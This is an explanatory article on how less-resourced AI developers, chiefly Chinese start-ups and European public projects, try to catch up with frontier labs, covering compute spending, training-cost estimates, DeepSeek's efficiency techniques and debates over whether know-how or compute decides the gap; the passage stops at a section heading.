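# How AI developers with fewer resources try to catch up, and what state funding adds

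## What it takes to catch up, and who is trying

The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies that spend billions of dollars a year on specialised chips. Chinese start-ups, smaller companies in Europe and the United States, universities, and government-backed national projects build models with far less. They try to keep up by adopting published techniques, training on the outputs of stronger models, adapting models that others have released, and using public money. How well this works affects which countries will depend on foreign suppliers and how long the first company to reach a new capability remains the only one with it.

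The difference between developers is easiest to measure in compute, the computing power used to develop and run models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines a "compute-poor" developer as one with around ten times less compute than the companies at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time. "Less-resourced developer" means the same thing.

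### How large the difference is

At the end of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

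The followers' spending is harder to determine, but two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. From those accounts, Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two combined. Epoch AI's breakdown of the spending, in millions of dollars, covers a different period for each company, so the last column scales the shorter periods up to a year.

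| Company | Period | Research and training | Serving users | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 180 | 240 |
| Zhipu AI | January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 192 | 384 |

At a yearly rate, the two start-ups' combined spending comes to $624 million, and Anthropic's $6.8 billion is about eleven times that. Epoch AI took its Anthropic figures from press reports. Anthropic later reported in its share prospectus that it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to the Reuters story in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That raises the ratio to nearly twelve. The yearly figure for the start-ups is rough, since both were growing and probably spent more later in the year. Denain and Wu also note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute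 spending* (2026) that Zhipu's research figure covers only computing services bought from others, not its own hardware. Even so, the two start-ups compete separately, and Anthropic spent about 19 times as much as Zhipu and 30 times as much as MiniMax.

The gap looks similar in the first half of 2026. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the same period, MiniMax (2026) reported $297 million of research and development spending, and Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Anthropic's figure is about ten times the two start-ups' combined total, even though theirs includes researchers' pay and Anthropic's covers only compute.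 Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American labs' advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### Who the followers are

MiniMax and Zhipu belong to a group of Chinese developers that also includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and teams inside large companies such as Alibaba. American export controls restrict which advanced chips these developers can buy. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which draws on the two companies' prospectuses, MiniMax sold mainly to consumers in 2025, claimed more than 212 million users for the first nine months of the year and owned no training clusters, while Zhipu's business included installing systems on customers' premises. In the first half of 2026, however, MiniMax earned 63% of its revenue from its developer platform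 and services to businesses, up from 30% a year earlier.

A shortage of compute has not kept these companies out of the market. At one point in mid-July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Chinese models held all of the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models. (This flatters them somewhat, because most people who use Claude, for one, do not go through OpenRouter.)

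Among Western followers, Mistral AI in France trains its own models, while Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. In September 2025, three Swiss public institutions, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, released Apertus, a model trained on text in over 1,000 languages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes Apertus and EuroLLM as European responses to a global race for infrastructure. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on Apertus's successor, presents models from public institutions as the alternative to depending on a few providers. Countries apply the same reasoning when they build national, or "sovereign", models with state backing to avoid relying on foreign suppliers.

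### What goes into a model

A developer needs compute, know-how, data and staff. Compute takes the most money, and made up more than half of total expenses at each of Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu in 2025. While a chip is busy with one company's work, other companies can't use it. But many developers can use the same know-how, such as a training technique, at once. Know-how also often reaches people who did not pay for the research behind it, which economists call a spillover.

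Staff take their know-how with them when they change employers, but the leading developers bid for them too. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. Developers get some of their data from the open web and increasingly generate it with existing models.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Later stages turn this predictor into something useful. A central one is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring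 attempts more likely.

Zhipu took GLM-5 through the whole sequence. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, a middle stage that let the model handle longer texts, and then three rounds of RL, one each on reasoning, long multi-step tasks and general behaviour.

Zhipu released GLM-5 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, or weights. Developers of open-weight models typically keep the training data and much of the training recipe private. The Apertus team publishes these too, so it calls its models fully open. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones.

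Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs, and serving users. Experiments show which ideas work before a developer commits to an expensive run. Together with other exploratory work, such as generating synthetic data and training models that are never released, they take up most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax over slightly later periods.

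These shares matter for catching up because a follower that can learn from the leaders what works should be able to skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Zhipu's does not, and MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

The share of compute that goes to serving users varies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

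### Measuring a training run

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule goes back to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use it to compare 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

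The rule comes close to the developers' estimate for the larger Apertus model. That model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, so estimates of their training compute should count only the active parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token. Training on 28.5 trillion tokens gives an estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate nearly 19 times as large.

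Apertus, from a Swiss public project, and GLM-5, from a Chinese start-up, were released five months apart and used almost the same amount of compute in pretraining. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. Apertus never came close to that score. Something other than pretraining compute must explain the difference. It may be GLM-5's architecture, its data (the Apertus team used only permissively licensed sources), the RL stages, which the figure of 6.8 × 10²⁴ leaves out, or the experiments done beforehand.

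A single training run costs little by the leaders' standards. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the speed a chip actually achieves and multiplying by its hourly rent. With chips running at a quarter of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour, GLM-5's 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 7.7 million chip-hours and cost about $15 million. Their full range of assumptions gives a cost between $8 million and $38 million. Apertus used 4,096 chips for about 90 days, less than half a percent of the number of chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Many developers can afford one respectable training run, but very few can afford the years of experiments needed to work out what to put into it.

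### When a method closes the gap

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer turns it into capability. Mertens and colleagues found that techniques common to the whole field raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the oldest models in their data (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the newest (mid-2024 to early 2025), so reaching a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, took 7.5 times less compute.

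A gain of that size narrows the gap only if the method helps the follower more than the leader, a condition Epoch AI puts at the centre of its essay. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If a new technique doubles the efficiency of both, they have 200 and 20 effective units, and the ratio is still 10 to 1. If the technique instead triples the follower's efficiency and does nothing for the leader, they have 100 and 30, and the ratio falls to about 3.3 to 1.

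Some techniques widen the gap because they help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is one example. A technique that tripled the leader's efficiency but only doubled the follower's would increase the leader's advantage from 10 to 1 to 15 to 1.

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the leader's compute itself grew at that rate, it would offset a follower's one-off threefold gain in less than ten months, unless the follower's compute was growing too.

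A shared gain still helps the follower. With 20 effective units instead of 10, it can build a model that used to be out of its reach, perhaps one the leader built a year earlier. "Catching up" can therefore mean reaching a fixed level of capability some time after the leader did. That delay is the lag, usually counted in months. "Catching up" can also mean drawing level with a frontier that keeps moving. A developer may do the first repeatedly without ever doing the second, and much of the disagreement about followers comes from people using the term differently.

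### The routes, and the quarrel over them

The cheapest way to catch up is to adopt techniques that others publish or reconstruct the ones they keep secret. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, lets a developer gain capability without repeating all the work that produced it. A developer can also license a closed model or adapt an open-weight one, for example through continued pretraining, which is further broad training on new data such as text in another language. The Apertus team used continued pretraining on its own model, training the larger version of Apertus 1.5 to handle images and sound with 2 trillion additional tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. Governments can also supply money, chips or time on a public supercomputer.

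People who study or finance these efforts disagree about which of them are worth it. Optimists think know-how spreads fast enough to keep followers close behind, since the leaders pay for the failed experiments and everyone else learns from the results. Epoch AI is more doubtful, guessing that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it, and that compute remains the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

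People also disagree about what a smaller company or country should do. Some argue that it should adapt or license existing models and spend its money on using them. Advocates of national models reply that a country relying on someone else's model can have its access cut off, and that the state should pay for a model of its own. The cost of such a model depends on who is right about compute. A modest public budget can be enough to get fairly close to the frontier if know-how matters most, but if compute does, the government has to obtain chips every year on a scale similar to the leading developers'.

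## The view that know-how spreads and followers catch up

Optimists argue that followers can catch up because copying is easier than inventing. Shortly after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded in a post quoted by Mint that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." Altman was defending the value of doing something new, but his remark also implies that a lead built on know-how will not last.

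Chinese labs publish their models and methods and build on one another's work. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that this lets them innovate near the frontier with far less compute. Alibaba trained its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, on about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 33 times as much. Yet the gap in capability narrowed that year. Luong adds that scarcity itself pushes developers to look for alternatives to scale. Epoch AI partly agrees, because a failed gamble costs a leader more when its training runs are many times larger.

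### How know-how gets out

Know-how spreads most directly through papers and open code, which anyone can read. An open-weight model also comes with a configuration that shows how its developer put it together. DeepSeek has both used and contributed to this public work. For example, V3 learns during training to predict two tokens ahead instead of one, an idea its engineers took from Gloeckle and colleagues, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

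The leaders now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) concluded that the leaders' advances were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, along with leaks and independent rediscovery. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. Researchers who move can bring knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as which promising ideas failed at scale.

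A follower also learns that a goal is achievable just from hearing that a rival has reached it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. Before a breakthrough, a research director has to weigh both the cost of a project and the chance that the whole approach won't work. Afterwards that risk is mostly gone, and a company can put many more people on the problem.

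The last channel is reconstruction. Customers can see what a product does, how long it takes and what it costs, and engineers can work backwards from there to a method that would behave the same way. (Distillation is a separate route, and people dispute how much followers owe to it.)

### Two fast reproductions

In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence far better than earlier systems did. Outsiders knew the outline of the design, but not the detailed architecture, the quantity that training minimised, or the training tricks. They knew that it used attention, the mechanism by which Transformers relate the parts of an input to each other, that one trained system went from related protein sequences to a finished structure, and that its last stage handled rotations in space consistently.

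About seven months later a small academic team had a working counterpart, RoseTTAFold, which it published on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind's paper came out. On proteins from the competition where AlphaFold 2 became known, RoseTTAFold scored an average of 80.3 on a 100-point measure of structural match, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used half as much training compute. So an outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy on an academic budget, but some of the performance seems to have depended on details the team did not have.

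Commercial followers reproduced OpenAI's o1 even faster. OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", in September 2024. It works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps, hidden from the user, before answering. Less than three months later, Alibaba released its own reasoning model, QwQ, a week after DeepSeek previewed its R1 model. Mint reported that both came before Google's first reasoning model, which was released in December. DeepSeek published R1 in full in January 2025.

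Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If that guess is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was somewhat longer than the gap between release dates. Reasoning was also unusually valuable to copy, because it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

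### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model that shows what a follower can do with its own know-how. Nic Lane of Cambridge University told Mint that V3's efficiency came from a series of small improvements rather than one big idea. DeepSeek became known for four techniques.

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of V3's 61 layers have 256 experts each, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores all 256, runs the token through the eight with the highest scores and the shared one, and adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. V3 therefore has 671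 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

Keeping the experts evenly busy is difficult. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, which the training system lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The adjustment affects which experts the layer picks, but not how much weight their results get.

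According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token.

**Multi-head latent attention.** When a model writes an answer, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer, so that it need not recompute them. This store, the KV cache, fills up the chip's memory when texts are long. V3's attention has 128 parallel "heads", each with keys and values of 128 numbers, which would make 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses them into a single vector of 512 numbers, from which the model can recover what each head needs, and adds 64 numbers that record the token's position. The cache per token is then

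576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

or about 70 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by having several heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes. For a text of 100,000 tokens that is 7 gigabytes against 52. The saving comes mostly when the model is in use, so it matters for serving customers and also for RL, where a model has to generate huge numbers of attempts.

**8-bit training.** Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. To fit a set of numbers into the 8-bit range, the software scales them by the largest, so one extreme value can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers scaled them in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also found that their chips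 rounded too much when adding up long sums, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, they moved the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 terms. They kept a few sensitive parts, including attention, at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's loss (its error in predicting text) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

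**GRPO.** DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), ten months before V3. In RL, it isn't enough to know that an answer scored well. The training method also needs a baseline, meaning how well the model could have been expected to do on that problem. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, often one as large as the model itself. GRPO has the model answer the same problem many times and uses the group's average:

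advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the extra network means keeping two copies of the model in memory instead of three. But GRPO usually needs many more attempts per problem. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, since every score then equals the average.

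### What V3 cost, and what the figure leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, that took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using 250 billion operations per token, which includes attention, gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Either way, V3 needed about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it beat that model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, V3 scored 64.4 after pretraining alone, against Llama's 52.8.

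The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour and arrived at $5.576 million, including $5.328 million for pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states explicitly that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure became famous, and people often mistook it for the price of building such a model from nothing. It counts only chip rental, so it leaves out salaries. It also leaves out the cost of the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate after pretraining.

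The report gives enough detail to estimate a small part of the missing compute. DeepSeek tested two techniques, predicting an extra token and a new way of balancing experts, by training eight trial models, some with the technique being tested and some without. The largest had 229 billion parameters. By the same rule, the eight runs used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the final run. This total covers only the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish on these two techniques, both of which worked.

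V3 is therefore good evidence that a follower can train a strong model cheaply once it knows how. It is much weaker evidence of what it costs to find out how. But another company that reads the report can skip many of DeepSeek's experiments.

### What the models of 2026 added

The best-known Chinese models of 2026 are built on the same foundations but are much larger. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The last column shows the six-operations rule applied to one token.

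| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 | 49 | 294 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800 | 104 | 624 |

DeepSeek's main advance was in handling very long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer. One merges the cached entries of neighbouring tokens, and each new token attends only to the most relevant merged entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. DeepSeek kept GRPO and adopted Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. DeepSeek's developers judged that they were three to six months behind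 the frontier in reasoning.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 builds partly on know-how from DeepSeek, another follower. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released configuration that 24 of the model's 93 layers use a variant of DeepSeek's attention method, MLA. The other 69 use Moonshot's own method, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text is. Each token uses 16 of the model's 896 experts.

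These models weaken the idea that clever methods can replace compute, because their developers used both. Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Kimi K3 was near the frontier on popular benchmarks but, unlike R1, did not sell at a discount. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

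### Cheaper training helps everyone

If techniques keep improving and chips keep getting cheaper, the cost of reaching any given capability falls. Pilz and colleagues analyzed how this affects competition. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of training spending. It depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much performance those operations yield. Compute efficiency has risen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

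Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the leader. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and costs fall fourfold a year. In two years, a company could train it for $6.25 million, but the leader's $100 million would buy training that costs $1.6 billion today.

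Capabilities therefore spread, but the largest spender still gets each new one first. Pilz, Heim and Brown initially made the simplifying assumptions that every developer's spending stays constant, that all have equal access to better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. They then relaxed these assumptions. In practice, leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some advances to themselves, which widens the gap. But when a leader releases its model's parameters, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it.

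The leader's advantage shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a richer company gains nothing by doing it slightly better. A ceiling does not help the follower much in zero-sum contests such as trading, where the company with a slightly better system can win most of the reward.

### The meek-models argument

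Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, went further and argued that small developers will approach the leaders even without a hard ceiling on usefulness, because each further increase in compute does less. They start from a published estimate of how a language model's loss falls as training compute C grows:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times the compute cuts the rest by only about 30%.

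They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year) and better algorithms (2.8 times as much effective compute each year). The leader starts at $1,000 too, but its spending grows 3.57-fold a year. With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and then starts to shrink. By year ten the leader is spending nearly $340 million on a run, and its advantage is down to about 0.09. The gap keeps shrinking because both developers have less and less avoidable error left to remove.

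The losses converge, but the meek developer's lag in effective compute grows. On the same assumptions, the meek developer at year ten has as much effective compute as the leader had just after year five, and at year twenty it is almost ten years behind. It catches up only in the sense that being behind makes less and less difference to its loss.

The early evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the scores of models that could be run for a small fixed price had moved much closer to those of the best models. Their theory is mainly about how models that are cheap to train compare with the best ones, but for that comparison they had only parameter counts. These suggested a constant or growing gap, and they called the data inconclusive.

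### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that models have a fixed target, which is to predict text that people wrote. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by RL or from data that other models generate. Such a model can learn skills that are not in human text, so the leader may not reach a limit soon. This is a serious gap in the argument, because much recent progress has come from RL.

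Whether the gap closes depends just as much on how it is measured. In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues proved that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper bound, such as a test score capped at 100%. On a measure with no upper bound, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (C), more slowly than log log C.

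The same progress can narrow the gap between follower and leader on one measure and widen it on another. In some tasks with many steps, one slip ruins the whole. If a follower's model fails on 1% of steps and the leader's on 0.5%, the follower has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps and the leader one of 138. If the error rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.01%, the two models are almost equal in accuracy per step, at 99.9% and 99.99%, but the follower can finish about 690 steps with the same even chance and the leader about 6,900. A customer who needs short, checkable pieces of work will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a month-long project will pay for the leader's model.

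Fogelson and colleagues expect capability to be widely spread in some fields and concentrated in others. It is widely spread in chess, for example, where a cheap phone can now beat any human champion. Better engines exist, but they make no difference for that purpose.

The model also relies on progress that everyone shares. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers improve more slowly and convergence takes longer, though it still happens eventually as long as some progress leaks out. That can take a long time, and until then the leader wins any contract that goes to the best model, however small its lead. Who has gained from better algorithms is an empirical question.

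### Leaders copy followers too

One objection is that know-how also flows from followers to leaders. Epoch AI notes that large labs read the academic literature, study open models and hire from universities and smaller companies. OpenAI can read about a technique like MLA or GRPO as easily as Moonshot can. Know-how may even flow more easily to the leaders, since followers publish their weights and methods while the leaders mostly do not. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, faster than any of the Chinese labs.

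Luong counts it as a success that techniques from Chinese labs have become industry standards. But this counts against the view that followers are catching up, because a standard helps everyone who adopts it, including the leaders. DeepSeek also popularized Luong's two main examples, mixture-of-experts and chain-of-thought reasoning, but did not invent them.

Optimists answer that followers gain more from copying than the leader does, because the leader's work shows them which direction to take. The leader can pick up another method from a follower, but it has nobody ahead to show it where to go next. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists this advantage among the possible reasons for the rapid progress of Chinese labs, along with distillation and benchmarks that are easy to train for.

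Even if the leader copies everything and the ratio of compute never changes, the lag can still be short. The growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues imply that a follower whose spending grows as fast as the leader's increases its effective compute 14-fold a year. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, it reaches each level about ten months after the leader. If neither increases its spending, effective compute grows only through cheaper chips and better algorithms, and the lag is about 20 months. If only the leader's spending grows, the lag lengthens every year. Even when know-how spreads freely, how far behind a follower ends up depends heavily on whether it can keep buying more compute.

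## The view that compute decides who stays at the frontier

People who think compute decides who stays at the frontier accept that know-how spreads, but they argue that it also spreads to the leaders and so can't make up for a large difference in chips. Epoch AI made the fullest case in an April 2026 essay, which considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. The last two mainly help a follower catch up, so a follower that wants to overtake the leaders has to invent something. Epoch AI considers whether each approach helps the follower much more than it helps the leader.

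### Inventing better methods

New techniques often work in a small model and fail in a large one, so a developer has to test them at several sizes before risking a full training run. A company with more chips can test more ideas at larger sizes.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Over slightly later twelve-month periods, Zhipu spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. Excluding final training runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments and other exploratory work, Zhipu about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. OpenAI's exploratory spending was about 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's.

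Epoch AI also thinks the richest companies probably have the best researchers, since they pay more and often poach from other labs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Anthropic puts less weight on talent, arguing that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and that a shortage of compute holds them back. (Anthropic competes with these labs and wants to close what it calls loopholes in the export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion.)

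As historical evidence, Epoch AI cites the fact that OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI concedes, the inventors may not have needed much compute. Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original Transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. Breakthroughs also attract investment, so some companies may have a lot of compute because they invented something. But Epoch AI's argument requires only that there be no reason to expect followers to invent faster than leaders, and it is hard to find one.

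### Copying the leaders' methods

A follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI supposes that this takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it nearly doubles in those three months. The follower usually also needs time to work out the method's details, as the teams that reproduced AlphaFold 2 and o1 did.

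Copying has not removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on exploratory work than on final training runs, although some of that work may be on their own inventions.

Economists have measured how much companies in other industries benefit from each other's research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. That is a substantial benefit, but Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could offset a tenfold disadvantage. The comparison is loose, since market value is not the same as capability and an AI developer may learn more from its rivals than a typical company does.

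Epoch AI finds that training on the leaders' outputs favours followers more clearly, though probably not by a factor of ten. It concludes that the three approaches together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, but does not rule out that they could, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. That would follow if effective compute at the frontier grew about 13-fold a year, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues give. But ChinaTalk reports a lead of only about seven months, based on public releases. So either followers gain a good deal from the leaders' work, or compute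 matters less than IFP assumes.

### What Chinese developers say

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, according to eWeek. He said of Chinese developers that "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". If he is right, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute, because Chinese developers have to serve their customers before they can experiment.

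Lin's description fits a company with as many users as Alibaba better than it fits the start-ups, whose problem was the size of their whole compute budget. According to their 2025 accounts, MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on compute for research and training as on compute for serving users, and Zhipu spent about twenty times as much.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief AI scientist, warned at the same event that the gap between China and the United States may be widening. Tang said public tests may understate the American lead because American companies keep many models to themselves, while Chinese developers have released many of their most capable ones. Speakers estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years.

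Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could lead AI in three to five years, as had happened in electric vehicles, if China made progress in chipmaking, businesses adopted AI more widely and developers put more resources into basic research. But he also said that Chinese developers were good at getting the most out of a few chips and unwilling to take risks on a new paradigm. This counts against the idea that scarcity makes followers more inventive. Scarcity may push them to make known methods more efficient, which is useful but unlikely to put them ahead.

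Researchers and investors in China had reached a similar view a year earlier, just after DeepSeek released R1. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that dozens of them held a closed meeting and concluded that demand for compute was still strong and that no company had enough. All these people would benefit from more chips, so they have some reason to stress the shortage. But a lab leader trying to impress investors or customers would be unlikely to say that the gap was growing.

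### Reinforcement learning needs more compute

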